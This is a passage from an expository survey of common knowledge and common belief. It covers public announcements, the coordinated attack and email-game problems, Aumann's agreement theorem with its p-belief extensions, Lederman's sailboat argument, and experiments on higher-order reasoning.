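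If the father asks his question without making the statement first, the children answer "no" every time, even when each can see several muddy foreheads. A child who was the only muddy one would also answer "no" to the first question, so the answers never rule out a state. When k children are muddy, "someone is muddy" is mutual knowledge of order k − 1 before the father speaks, and the children need order k. His statement makes it mutual knowledge of every order, provided it is common knowledge that the children know whatever he announces publicly. Telling each child privately that someone is muddy would not help them.

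### Repeating an announcement

Announcing F a second time changes nothing, because F concerns only the die. But a statement about what the players believe can become false when someone announces it. For example, "the roll is at most 4, but player 2 does not know it" is true only when the roll is 2. If someone announces it then, player 2 learns that the roll is 2 and so knows that it is at most 4, which makes the statement false. Logicians call it a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed how odd it is to assert "p, but I do not believe p".

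Yamada (2026), in *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements*, studies what happens when someone repeats the same statement indefinitely. An announcement in this paper deletes every link to a state where the statement is false but keeps the states themselves, so the model can also represent announcements of falsehoods. Yamada proves that the model eventually stops changing and that the statement is then common belief at every state. The model stops changing because each repetition that changes it deletes at least one link, and deleted links never return, although an infinite model may need transfinitely many repetitions. When a repetition deletes nothing, no link leads to a state where the statement is false, so everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on.

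This common belief can be empty. After the first announcement of the Moore sentence at 2, the only remaining links lead to 2, where the sentence is now false, so a second announcement deletes them too. Neither player then considers any state possible, so in the logic both believe every statement, including contradictions. A Bayesian player could not make this update, because it would require conditioning on an event with no states. Yamada proves that if repeating a statement always makes it false eventually, then in every model the same number of repetitions leaves the players considering no state possible.

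Yamada (2026) proves in *Properties of Public Announcements as Operators* that a finite model stops changing after at most as many announcements as it has states, though it often stops much sooner. In the muddy children puzzle with ten children, 1,023 states remain after the father says that at least one child is muddy. Repeatedly announcing "no child knows whether they are muddy" removes the states with one muddy child, then those with two, and so on, until none are left after ten announcements. If the father has not spoken, the same statement is true at all 1,024 states, so repeating it changes nothing.

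Repeatedly announcing a statement eventually eliminates every state in every model exactly when the statement can never be both true and common belief, as with the Moore sentence. The number of repetitions needed has no general limit, because some statements need more in larger models, even infinitely many. If a statement needs only finitely many in every model, a single finite number is enough for all models.

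### Messages that may not arrive

People who cannot meet may try to use messages in place of an announcement. Halpern and Moses discuss the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two army divisions are camped on hills on either side of an enemy and will win only if they attack together. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

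Suppose the first general proposes an attack at dawn and the message arrives. The first general does not know this and will not risk attacking alone. The second general sends a confirmation but does not know whether it arrived. Each delivery adds an order of knowledge, but however many messages arrive, the sender of the last one does not know whether it arrived.

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates two theorems that Halpern and Moses prove about this problem. The first is that when communication is not guaranteed, it can never become common knowledge that a message has arrived. The second is that if the generals follow a plan that never lets one attack without the other, then whenever they attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Together, the theorems imply that generals who start without a plan to attack can never guarantee a coordinated attack.

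Both theorems fit the definitions of common knowledge in a finite model. In the first, after n deliveries, one of the generals cannot tell whether there were n or n − 1, so a path leads back to the situation where no message arrived. In the second, "both are attacking" is an evident event because, whenever it is true, each general knows their own action and the plan guarantees that the other is attacking too.

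Halpern and Moses argue that practical distributed systems never attain strict common knowledge, because they cannot guarantee that two actions happen at exactly the same moment. Such systems can attain weaker forms, which correspond to actions that all the participants take eventually or within a fixed time of one another. By contrast, processors that base their knowledge on one shared memory have common knowledge of whatever any of them knows.

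### The email game

Generals who demand certainty are an extreme case. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) asked what players would do if they weighed the risks instead. Two players face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which. If it is the game where cooperation can benefit them, that player's computer sends a message to the other's. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, until a message is lost.

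In the investment game from the previous section, investing costs p and returns 1 if the other player also invests. Suppose investing can pay off only if a project is sound, and only player 1 learns whether it is. Oyama gives the players' posteriors for a version where the project is sound with probability 1 − ε and each message is lost with probability ε. At the end, each player sees how many messages their own computer sent.

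If player 1's computer has sent at least one message, either its last message was lost or player 2's reply to it was. The first case has probability proportional to ε and the second to (1 − ε)ε, because the message must arrive before the reply can be lost. Player 1 therefore assigns probability 1/(2 − ε) to the first case and (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) to the second. Player 2's posteriors have the same form. For ε = 0.1, they are about 0.526 and 0.474. Whatever a player sees, the shorter of the two possible exchanges is more likely.

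For any p of 1/2 or more, we can now run the procedure for common p-belief on the event that the project is sound:

| Round | Who no longer p-believes the event | Messages sent by 1 in the remaining states | Messages sent by 2 in the remaining states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 2, having sent 0 | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| 2 | Player 1, having sent 1 | 2 or more | 1 or more |
| 3 | Player 2, having sent 1 | 2 or more | 2 or more |
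| 4 | Player 1, having sent 2 | 3 or more | 2 or more |

In round 1, a player 2 who has received no message assigns probability (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is below 1/2, to the project being sound. In round 2, a player 1 who has sent one message assigns the same probability to player 2 having received it. Each later round removes the exchanges with one more message than those removed in the round before, and every exchange is eventually removed. The project's soundness is therefore never common p-belief for p of 1/2 or more. If investing costs at least 1/2, nobody invests.

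The model is the machine example with messages in place of seconds. If each message is lost with probability 0.01, the average exchange contains 99 messages. At that length, the players have mutual knowledge of order 98 that the project is sound, and they still do not invest. Rubinstein concludes that even a very large finite number of statements of the form "i knows that j knows that …" can leave players in a situation very different from common knowledge. The result depends on the cost. At ε = 0.1 and a cost of 0.47, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 always invests and player 1 invests whenever the project is sound.

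Coordination also depends on who hears what. *Faulty Communication* finds that players still fail to coordinate when messages are timed more realistically, and when groups of more than two meet publicly but never all together. They may also fail when they can choose whether to communicate. But *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players symmetrically, and they can then coordinate although the game is at most mutual knowledge. On this account, coordination depends on how the players communicate, not on how many orders of knowledge they reach.

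The previous section's method explains why a mediator can help. Suppose the mediator writes to both players when the project is sound, and each message goes missing independently with probability 0.1. A player who receives a message is certain that the project is sound and assigns probability 0.9 to the other player's message having arrived. The event that both messages arrive is therefore 0.9-evident, and whenever it occurs the project's soundness is common 0.9-belief, even though neither player knows that the other knows the project is sound.

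### More information, less common p-belief

A single message from player 1 with no confirmation works as well as the mediator. Player 1 gives probability 0.9 to its arrival, and a player 2 who receives it is certain that player 1 sent it. Once it arrives, the soundness of the project is common 0.9-belief. Automatic confirmations give both players more information, but they reduce the highest p for which soundness can be common p-belief to 0.474, because a player 1 who expects a confirmation and doesn't get one has reason to suspect that the message was lost.

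Morris isolates the effect with the machine example. If each player learns a pair of numbers, one of which is the running time, the event that the machine runs for at least one second is never common p-belief for p ≥ 1/2. If the players instead learn nothing about the running time, and the machine runs for less than a second with probability δ, both assign the event probability 1 − δ at every state. The event is then common (1 − δ)-belief at every state, including those where it is false.

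For example, let δ = 0.01, and suppose that investing costs 0.6 and pays off only if the machine runs for at least one second and the other player also invests. Without information, both players can always invest, and they succeed 99 per cent of the time, but with information nobody invests. Morris concludes that better information does not necessarily help people coordinate.

More information cannot destroy common belief with probability 1. A player who gives an event probability 1 in some cell also does so in every part of the cell that has positive probability. Each player is then certain of at least the same events as before, so every order of belief that held still holds. This argument fails for belief with probability p below 1, because an event can have probability 0.9 in a cell and 0 in part of it.

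### Opinions that are common knowledge

Players may tell each other their opinions instead of facts. Aumann (1976) proved that if two players share a prior, and it is common knowledge that player 1 gives an event A the posterior q₁ and player 2 gives it q₂, then q₁ = q₂. Players with different information may have different posteriors, but they cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that their differing posteriors cannot be common knowledge.

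The proof takes only a few lines. Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the actual state. M is a union of player 1's cells, and because q₁ is common knowledge, player 1's posterior for A is q₁ in each of them. So in every such cell C,

P(A ∩ C) = q₁ · P(C).

Adding these equations over all player 1's cells in M gives P(A ∩ M) = q₁ · P(M). M is also a union of player 2's cells, so the same argument gives P(A ∩ M) = q₂ · P(M). Since P(M) is positive, q₁ = q₂.

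The players must share a prior because both halves of the argument use the same P. Positive probability matters too, as the earlier example of Alice and Bob showed.

The agreement theorem requires the posteriors to be common knowledge, because two players can know each other's posteriors and still have different ones. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, and the event A = {a, d}. Player 1's cells are {a, b} and {c, d}, and player 2's are {a, b, c} and {d}. At a, player 1's posterior for A is 1/2 and player 2's is 1/3. Player 1 knows that player 2's posterior is 1/3, because it is 1/3 at both a and b. Player 2 knows that player 1's is 1/2, because it is 1/2 at every state.

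Player 2's posterior is not common knowledge. Player 2 cannot rule out state c. In c, player 1 could not rule out state d, and in d player 2 would be certain of A. So player 2 does not know that player 1 knows that player 2's posterior is 1/3.

### Taking turns to state an opinion

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, describe what happens if the players in such an example start talking. One player announces their posterior for A. The listener asks at which states the speaker would have announced that number, rules out all the others, and announces a revised posterior. The first speaker does the same with that number, and so on. In Aumann's example, at state a, the dialogue is:

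| Turn | Speaker | Posterior | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 1/2 | None, since player 1 would announce 1/2 at every state |
| 2 | Player 2 | 1/3 | Player 1 could now tell c from d |
| 3 | Player 1 | 1/2 | Player 2 rules out c, where player 1 would now have announced 0 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 1/2 | None |

Player 1 announces the same number twice. The first time it tells player 2 nothing, and the second time it changes player 2's mind.

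Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that with finitely many states every such dialogue ends in agreement after finitely many turns. Each announcement splits some of the listener's cells or none. A partition of n states has at most n cells, so at most 2(n − 1) announcements can split a cell. Once two consecutive announcements, one by each player, split nothing, no later announcement will. Each player then knows the other's posterior at every state, so both posteriors are constant on each cell of the meet. They are therefore common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal.

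In the die example at a roll of 3, player 1's posterior for E is 1 and player 2's is 2/3. If player 1 speaks first and announces 1, player 2 rules out 4, because player 1 would have announced 0 at 4. Player 2's cell {1, 3, 4} becomes {1, 3}, so player 2 also announces 1. Player 1 would have announced 1 at rolls of 1, 2 and 3 and 0 at the other rolls, so the announcement has the same effect as announcing E publicly.

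The players may agree without using all their information. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, each player sees a different one, and they tell each other how probable they think it is that the coins match. Each says 1/2 whatever they see, so the dialogue ends at once, even though their combined information settles the question. Halpern and Moses would call the answer distributed knowledge, because someone who knew everything that each player knows would know it.

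Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite list of alternating opinions could begin a dialogue between two rational players with a common prior, even though the players eventually agree. The one exception is that if a player announces 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately, because certainty amounts to having a proof. Otherwise, the players may repeat two different numbers for a thousand turns before they suddenly agree.

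The proof builds the model backwards from the last opinion. For example, the dialogue 1/4, 3/4, 3/4 can arise in a model with three states, whose probabilities are 1/4, 1/12 and 2/3, where A is true only at the first. Player 2 has no information about the state, and player 1 knows only whether it is the third. At the first state, player 2 first announces 1/4. Player 1 has ruled out the third state and announces 3/4. Player 2 then rules it out too and also announces 3/4.

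To add another opinion to the start of the dialogue, we add two states to each of the new first speaker's cells, one where A is true and one where it is false. We choose their probabilities so that the speaker would announce the required number in every cell, which tells the listener nothing. The listener can recognise the added states and would announce 1 or 0 there. When the listener instead announces a number strictly between 0 and 1, both players rule out the added states and the dialogue continues as before.

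The theorem lets us choose the states and the prior to fit the transcript, so an outsider who has only the transcript cannot conclude from a long disagreement, or from wild swings of opinion, that one of the speakers is irrational. Where the players' information is already known, as with the die, that information determines the whole dialogue.

### Opinions that are only common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989) proved an approximate version of Aumann's theorem: if the players' posteriors for an event are common p-belief, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved the bound to 1 − p. The improvement matters most when p is small, because for 0 < p ≤ 1/2 the old bound allows any difference, while the new one still excludes some.

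Suppose it is common p-belief at some state that player 1's posterior for A is r₁ and player 2's is r₂. Then some p-evident event G contains that state, and at every state in G both players p-believe that these are the posteriors. Let G₁ be the union of player 1's cells in which player 1 p-believes G, and define G₂ for player 2 in the same way.

1. In each cell of G₁, player 1's posterior for A is r₁. The cell contains a state in G, where player 1 p-believes that their posterior is r₁, and a player cannot give positive probability to a false statement about their own posterior. Averaging over the cells gives P(A | G₁) = r₁, and likewise P(A | G₂) = r₂.
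2. G lies inside both G₁ and G₂, and has probability at least p in every cell of either one. So G₁ and G₂ each have probability at least p given the other.
3. Let a be the probability of A given that both G₁ and G₂ are true. At least a fraction p of G₁ lies in the overlap, so r₁ is at least pa. The same argument for "not A" gives 1 − r₁ ≥ p(1 − a), so r₁ is at most pa + (1 − p). The same limits hold for r₂.

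Both posteriors therefore lie between pa and pa + (1 − p), so they differ by at most 1 − p. Showing only that each posterior is within 1 − p of a gives the weaker bound of 2(1 − p), because the two could lie on opposite sides of a.

At a roll of 3, the posteriors for E are 1 and 2/3. The players hold exactly these posteriors at 1 and 3, and {1, 3} is 1/2-evident, as the previous section showed. The posteriors are therefore common 1/2-belief, and their difference of 1/3 is within the theorem's bound of 1/2.

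Neeman gives an example in which the players' posteriors differ by exactly 1 − p. The states x, y and z have probabilities (1 − p)/(2 − p), p/(2 − p) and (1 − p)/(2 − p). Player 1's cells are {x, y} and {z}, player 2's are {x} and {y, z}, and the event is {x, y}. At y, player 1 is certain of the event and player 2 gives it probability p. Each player also gives {y} probability p there, so {y} is p-evident and the two posteriors are common p-belief. With p = 0.9, the states have probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11, and the posteriors are 1 and 0.9. No general bound on the difference can therefore be smaller than 1 − p.

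Pacuit and Yang ask how much of probability theory the result needs. They replace probabilities with Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern's plausibility measures, which assign each event a value from an ordered set where some values may not be comparable. Probabilities are a special case, and so are several other formal ways of representing uncertainty, such as rankings of how surprising events would be.

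Any version of the theorem needs a way to add and subtract plausibility values, since otherwise a difference between posteriors has no meaning. It also needs the averaging property that Aumann's proof uses. If the plausibility of A lies between two values given each of several disjoint cells, it must lie between the same two values given their union.

With these in place, Pacuit and Yang show that the agreement theorem is equivalent to a condition that does not mention players or their information. For probabilities, the condition is that if two events each have probability at least p given the other, then the probability of any third event given one of them differs from its probability given the other by at most 1 − p. In Neeman's proof, the two events are G₁ and G₂.

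Pacuit and Yang then prove the theorem in two ways. One proof follows Neeman and needs a form of multiplication to compute the plausibility of A given a large event in stages, through a smaller event. The other avoids multiplication but requires that, for any two players, one player's beliefs be at least as likely to be true as the other's.

Neither set of conditions implies the other. For example, we can evaluate each event with two probability distributions at once, so that its plausibility is a pair of numbers, and multiply the pairs term by term. In one of Pacuit and Yang's models, a statement has plausibility (1/2, 1/2) given that one player believes it and (1/4, 2/3) given that the other does. Neither pair is larger in both terms, so the pairs cannot be compared, although multiplication works. Pacuit and Yang report that their theorems cover conditional probability systems and lexicographic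 beliefs, in which players rank several probability distributions and use the later ones only to break ties. For belief models that do not meet the conditions, the agreement theorem typically fails or becomes trivial.

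## What the models assume, and whether people have common belief

When the die shows 3, player 1 can work out that player 2 believes F, the event that the roll is at most 4. To do this, player 1 must know which rolls make player 2 hear "1, 3 or 4" and how probable player 2 thinks each of those rolls is. Every calculation of higher-order belief in a partition model requires this kind of knowledge about the other players' partitions and priors.

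### What players know about the model

We make this assumption as soon as we treat beliefs as events. "Player 2 believes F" is the set {1, 3, 4}, so the statement "player 2 believes F exactly when the roll is 1, 3 or 4" is true at all six states. Players are certain of anything true at every state, so the statement is common belief, although nothing in the model explains how the players learned it.

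Aumann's agreement theorem tacitly assumes that the players have common knowledge of their partitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aumann defended this assumption by arguing that a state describes everything relevant, including each player's information. On this view, a player who is unsure of another's partition is unsure which state holds, and the modeller has left some states out.

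Suppose, for example, that player 1 does not know which rule player 2's whispers follow. Under rule a, player 2 hears "1, 3 or 4" or "2, 5 or 6", as before. Under rule b, player 2 hears "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "5 or 6". Player 2 knows the rule, and player 1 thinks the two rules are equally likely. The model now needs twelve states, one for each combination of roll and rule, such as 3b.

If both players knew that rule b applied, F would be common belief at a roll of 3, because both would believe F whenever it was true. In the twelve-state model, F is not common belief at 3b. At 3b player 2 cannot rule out 2b, at 2b player 1 cannot rule out 2a, and at 2a player 2 cannot rule out 5a, where F is false. Mutual belief in F holds to order 2 and fails at order 3.

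The larger model has its own partitions, and it assumes that player 2 knows how player 1 regards the two rules. We could add states to represent doubts about that, and so on. Brandenburger and Dekel (1993), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, avoid this regress by including every possible hierarchy of beliefs in the model from the start. A player's hierarchy consists of a probability distribution over the basic facts, a joint distribution over the basic facts and the other player's first distribution, and so on. They keep only coherent hierarchies, whose levels don't contradict one another, and assume that coherence is common belief.

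Each remaining hierarchy then determines exactly one probability distribution over the basic facts and the other player's hierarchies. This correspondence is a mathematical theorem, so ideal reasoners cannot be unsure of it. Someone who is unsure of another player's partition is unsure which hierarchy that player has, and the model already contains all the possible ones, so in this sense the assumption loses no generality.

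It does add an assumption in a finite model, which includes only a few of these hierarchies and so makes it common belief that the actual ones are among them. The six-state model of the die, for example, assumes common belief that rule a applies. The construction also requires beliefs to be probabilities, since Heifetz and Samet showed that there is no universal model for knowledge. The construction does not give the players a common prior.

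Michael Chwe's network model, described in the encyclopedia, shows how much can depend on knowing the network's structure. Four people each want to join a revolt only if at least three people join, counting themselves. Each knows how many participants their own contacts require. If the four form a square, each talking to two neighbours, nobody revolts, although everyone knows three people who are willing, including themselves. If three of them all talk to one another and the fourth talks to only one of the three, the three revolt. They have common knowledge of their willingness without any public announcement, because everyone knows who talks to whom.

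Fukuda (2021), in *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model*, gives a formal test of whether players are certain of a model. Take a function that assigns a value to each state. A player is certain of the function if, at every state, they believe whatever is true of its value there. Fukuda applies this to the function that assigns to each state everything a given player believes at it. Players are certain of their own belief function roughly when they are introspective. They are commonly certain of everyone's belief functions when two conditions hold:

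- Whenever a player believes an event, it is common belief that they believe it.
- Whenever a player does not believe an event, it is common belief that they do not.

The die model fails Fukuda's test. At a roll of 3, player 2 believes F, but it is not common belief that player 2 believes F. Player 1 knows what player 2 would hear at each roll, which is enough for the usual calculations, but does not always know what player 2 has heard. The test requires the players to know both.

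The test is so demanding that few interesting models pass it. If players are commonly certain of one another's beliefs, then whatever everyone believes is common belief, so higher-order beliefs add nothing. If their beliefs are also always true, they must all know the same things. Players with false beliefs can pass the test and still have different beliefs, as when one is always certain that a hidden coin shows heads and the other is always certain that it shows tails.

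Fukuda also shows that common belief in rationality still leads players to actions that survive iterated elimination even if they are not certain of one another's belief functions. It is enough that the players never believe contradictions, can combine their beliefs, and are certain of their own strategies and beliefs.

### Minds that hold finitely many beliefs

The psychologist Herbert Clark objected that common belief cannot describe people's mental states because it would require infinite mental capacity. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, replies that people already know infinitely many things. Someone who knows that there are no unicorns knows, for every positive whole number n, that there are not exactly n unicorns. Most of this knowledge is dispositional. The person has never thought about the number 4,812, for example, but would immediately agree that there are not exactly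 4,812 unicorns.

The comparison addresses the objection about infinity but not the one about complexity. Each fact about unicorns is about as easy to understand as the last, while a statement with eighteen nested beliefs is very hard even to understand. Whether people are disposed to believe it depends on how much time, paper and patience we imagine they have.

Under the fixed-point definition, a student needs to believe only that somebody made the remark about the late instructor in front of everyone. In a finite model, this does reduce what the student has to believe, because there are only finitely many events. After a public announcement of F, for instance, every order of belief in F is the same event, {1, 2, 3, 4}, so a player who believes that event believes every order.

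But the model treats statements that are true at the same states as the same event, and people do not. The step from the evident event to the higher orders also relies on monotonicity, and the objection is about whether people can reason this way. The evident event explains how ideal reasoners get every order from one observation, but it leaves open whether ordinary people do.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert's definition of common knowledge allows for this gap between ideal reasoners and ordinary people. She imagines that each person has a counterpart with the same perceptions and no limits on time, memory or reasoning. A fact is common knowledge in her sense if the counterparts would know it at every order, including transfinite ones, and each actual person knows that this is so.

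Lewis avoids the burden on memory by requiring only reasons to believe, but people act on the beliefs they actually hold. The encyclopedia describes a model by Sillari (2005) in which a person believes something only if they have reason to believe it and are aware of it. Someone who is aware of only three orders of belief may have reason to hold beliefs at every order but holds them at only three.

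Three orders of belief may be enough for many purposes. In a finite game, elimination of dominated actions stops after finitely many rounds, so a finite number of orders of belief in rationality excludes every action that common belief in rationality excludes. A limit on the number of orders matters more in the email game, where no finite number of delivered messages is enough to make the players act.

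### Small differences in what two people see

Lederman doubts that people have common knowledge, for a reason that applies even to ideal reasoners. Suppose two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, are on a game show. Each has a button and can clearly see the stage and the other's face. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with another boat picked at random. If the new mast is taller and both players press, each wins $1,000. If it is not taller, or if only one of them presses, whoever pressed pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall, so the fact that it is taller than 100 cm seems as public as any fact could be.

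Lederman's target is the principle that ideal reasoners have common knowledge of whatever is public between them, provided it is also public that they are ideal reasoners. The hosts tell both players publicly how eyesight works. By the principle, the players then have common knowledge of three things:

- Each player knows whatever follows logically from what they know.
- If the mast looks r cm tall to a player, then for all that player knows, it is r cm tall.
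- If the mast looks r cm tall to a player, then for all that player knows, it looks 0.97r cm tall to the other.

The figure 0.97 comes from psychophysics, the study of how accurately people perceive physical quantities. Lederman supposes that people comparing two masts whose heights differ by 3 per cent pick the taller one 80 per cent of the time, which is not reliable enough for knowledge. Two experiments on similar tasks found values of about 2 and 4 per cent for this difference. The argument works with any positive percentage.

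Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. For all he knows, it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. He also knows that if it does, then for all she knows, it looks about 282 cm tall to him. Each further step lowers the height by 3 per cent, to about 97 cm at step 37. By the second premise, mutual knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm must fail by order 38. The players therefore lack common knowledge of something public, and Lederman concludes that the principle is false.

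The zigzag resembles Kajii and Morris's example of two players who read a dial with slightly different results. But Lederman argues from premises about what people know, so his conclusion does not depend on a choice of states and partitions. His argument also holds if both players know their own minds perfectly, since each step uses only one player's ignorance of how things look to the other.

Lederman extends the argument from heights to everything else. If width, curvature and colour vary as well, the chain runs from a sailboat to a sheet of canvas hanging from a pole, and from spoken words to animal noises. It can also run from Roman's appearance to that of a rock. Since rocks know nothing, the two players then have no common knowledge of anything. This result assumes that the facts about perception are public among the players, and Lederman grants that people rarely have public information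 of that kind. He treats the claim that nobody ever has common knowledge as a hypothesis worth exploring, not as something he has proved.

Switching to p-belief helps only if p is low enough. Lederman extends the argument to common p-belief by assuming that someone to whom the mast looks r cm tall does not p-believe that it looks nearly as tall to the other player. When errors are equally likely in either direction, this is plausible for p above 1/2, as in the dial example. But in the game show, pressing pays whenever the other player presses with probability at least 1/11 and the mast is taller. A player to whom the mast looks just over 150 cm tall would give a probability of about 1/2 to the event that it looks taller than 150 cm to both players. That event is therefore 1/11-evident, and pressing is an equilibrium. If the penalty were $10,000, the threshold would be 10/11 and the zigzag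 could prevent coordination.

The encyclopedia reports a reply by Immerman (2021), who denies that the ignorance continues all the way down, because people often know of gaps. If both players know that someone has stolen every boat with a mast between 100 and 300 cm, neither has to consider that the mast might look 291 cm tall to the other. In a partition model, such a gap breaks the path between states, so the meet can have more than one cell.

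Players who occasionally mistake a mast on one side of the gap for one on the other can still have common p-belief with p close to 1. Suppose that the show owns only two boats, with masts of 50 and 300 cm, that it picks each with equal probability, and that each player independently mistakes one for the other once in a thousand times. A player who takes the mast to be the tall one gives probability 0.998 to the other player doing the same. Whenever both do, they therefore have common 0.998-belief that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

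In *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, Bozdag and Roy (2025) accept that Roman and Columba lack common knowledge of the mast's height in the iterated sense, but argue that the height is public in Lewis's sense. The players' shared environment gives each of them reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, reason to believe that the other has reason to believe it, and so on. A player can have reason to believe something without ruling out that it is false.

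The zigzag can therefore continue without ruling out common reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Roman has reason to believe that if the mast were 291 cm tall, Columba would have reason to believe it was roughly that height. But Roman has no reason to believe that it is 291 cm tall. He merely cannot rule it out, so he cannot conclude that Columba has reason to believe the mast is about that height. Bozdag and Roy build a model in which each player considers several heights possible and has most reason to believe the true one. In this model, chains of "Roman considers it possible that Columba considers it possible that …" lead below 100 cm, yet at every order the players have reason to believe that the mast is taller than that.

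The two sides agree that publicity does not guarantee iterated common knowledge, but they disagree about whether something similar should replace it. Lederman suspects that the examples of public information have no interesting psychological feature in common, while Bozdag and Roy think that Lewis identified one. Lederman's argument also works for justified belief, but only if Roman has no justified belief that the mast does not look 291 cm tall to Columba. A supporter of Lewis can reject the corresponding assumption about reasons to believe.

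Their model does not settle this dispute. Its states record the height of the mast but not how it looks to each player, and both players' strongest reasons support the true height. The model therefore leaves out the case Lederman's argument relies on, in which the mast looks taller to one player than to the other. It also recovers only something weaker than common belief with certainty, because the players never exclude the alternatives.

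Lederman argues that people can coordinate without common knowledge or common belief. Roman needs to know that Columba will press, and he can know it from experience, since people usually do their part when it is obvious what would be best for everyone. Common knowledge of the payoffs, the height and the players' rationality would not be enough for him to know this, because nobody pressing is also an equilibrium. The philosopher Richmond Thomason replies that such sceptical objections call for a philosophical answer, not a technical one. According to the encyclopedia, he wants more attention to the thought processes through which shared attitudes arise.

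### How many orders people act on

In *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) measured how many orders of belief in others' rationality show up in people's choices. Her subjects played ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on their own choice and that of the next player in the ring. With four players, player 4 has one action that is best whatever anyone else does. Player 3 can work out what to do if they believe that player 4 is rational. Player 2 must also believe that player 3 believes this, and player 1 needs one more order of belief.

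Each subject took every position in two games that differed only in player 4's payoffs. Kneeland assumed that people who do not reason as far as player 4 will not react to the difference. For example, someone who is rational but holds no beliefs about others' rationality should change their choice as player 4 and keep it the same in the other positions. The last column below shows how often two people drawn at random from such a population would both meet the condition:

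| Condition | Share of subjects | Both members of a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 93% | 86% |
| Rational, and believes others are rational | 71% | 50% |
| Rational, with second-order belief in others' rationality | 44% | 19% |
| Rational, with third-order belief or higher | 22% | 5% |

Data like these can refute common belief in rationality but cannot confirm it. One missing order is enough to show that a person lacks it, and on Kneeland's assumption 78 per cent of her subjects did not reach the third order. The remaining 22 per cent might have stopped there or held every higher order too, since a ring of four players does not test any order above the third. A longer ring would test more orders, but still only finitely many.

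Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can also significantly affect the order an experimenter assigns to a person, and so invalidate it. They propose a new class of games, called e-ring games, and compare how the same people are classified in these and in standard games.

Low orders of reasoning do not show why people stop, either. Someone may be unable to reason further, or may be able to but doubt that others can. Most models of limited reasoning assume that players respond to opponents who reason to some finite level. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, designed and tested a way to detect beliefs that fall outside these models, such as the belief that an opponent can reason further than oneself. A person with that belief cannot predict the opponent by working through the opponent's reasoning.

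### Public events and coordination

Beliefs about rationality are a demanding case, and people may do better with beliefs about an event they have witnessed together. Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, asked people to imagine themselves in a stag hunt. Two hunters who cannot talk to each other each choose between meeting to catch large prey and safely hunting small prey alone. People chose to meet more often when they learned about the large prey from a public smoke signal than from a series of one-way messages. Similar scenarios gave similar results.

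The result shows that publicity affects choices, but not that people reason about one another's beliefs when they choose. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, point out that corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without having any beliefs. People might likewise respond directly to public signals.

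They therefore asked people what the characters in a story believe. In their first study, 60 participants each read three stories. In one, Edward and his neighbour Sally are watering their garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another version, only Edward is there, and Sally's roommate calls her to tell her about the crash and that Edward saw it. In a third version, the roommate also tells Edward about that call, so each knows that the other knows. Participants then rated, on a 100-point scale, how certain they were that Edward had thoughts such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", with up to six levels of nesting.

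When the event was public, average certainty was 88 for the event itself and 76, 74 and 73 for two, four and six levels of nested belief. Certainty at these levels was much lower when only Sally knew that the other knew. But participants also credited characters with nested beliefs that the stories did not support. Two of the researchers made the same mistake when designing the second study, and the third noticed it too late to change the design.

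Nobody can rate an infinite list, so the researchers showed participants a sentence with eighteen levels of nested knowledge and the views of three imaginary commentators. One commentator said that Edward and Sally have this knowledge however many levels we add, one denied it, and one had no idea. In the public version, 63 per cent of participants agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23 per cent in the version where only Sally knew that the other knew.

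A second study, with 57 participants, replaced the stories with animations of two security guards and a coffee spill. When the guards saw the spill and each other, 90 per cent of participants sided with the first commentator. When each guard saw the spill from a hiding place, unaware of the other, 18 per cent did.

Most participants thus accepted a claim about all the levels in a single judgement, as the fixed-point definition and Lewis's account would suggest. But they were judging what two fictional characters had reason to believe, not reporting their own beliefs, and the researchers count any sufficiently credible belief as knowledge. The researchers also scored the answers against an ideal observer who infers every level from a public event, an inference Lederman rejects. If he is right, Edward and Sally could have all six levels that participants rated, since he expects knowledge of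 everyday events to fail only well beyond order 37, but the commentator whom most participants supported would still be wrong because the claim covered every level.
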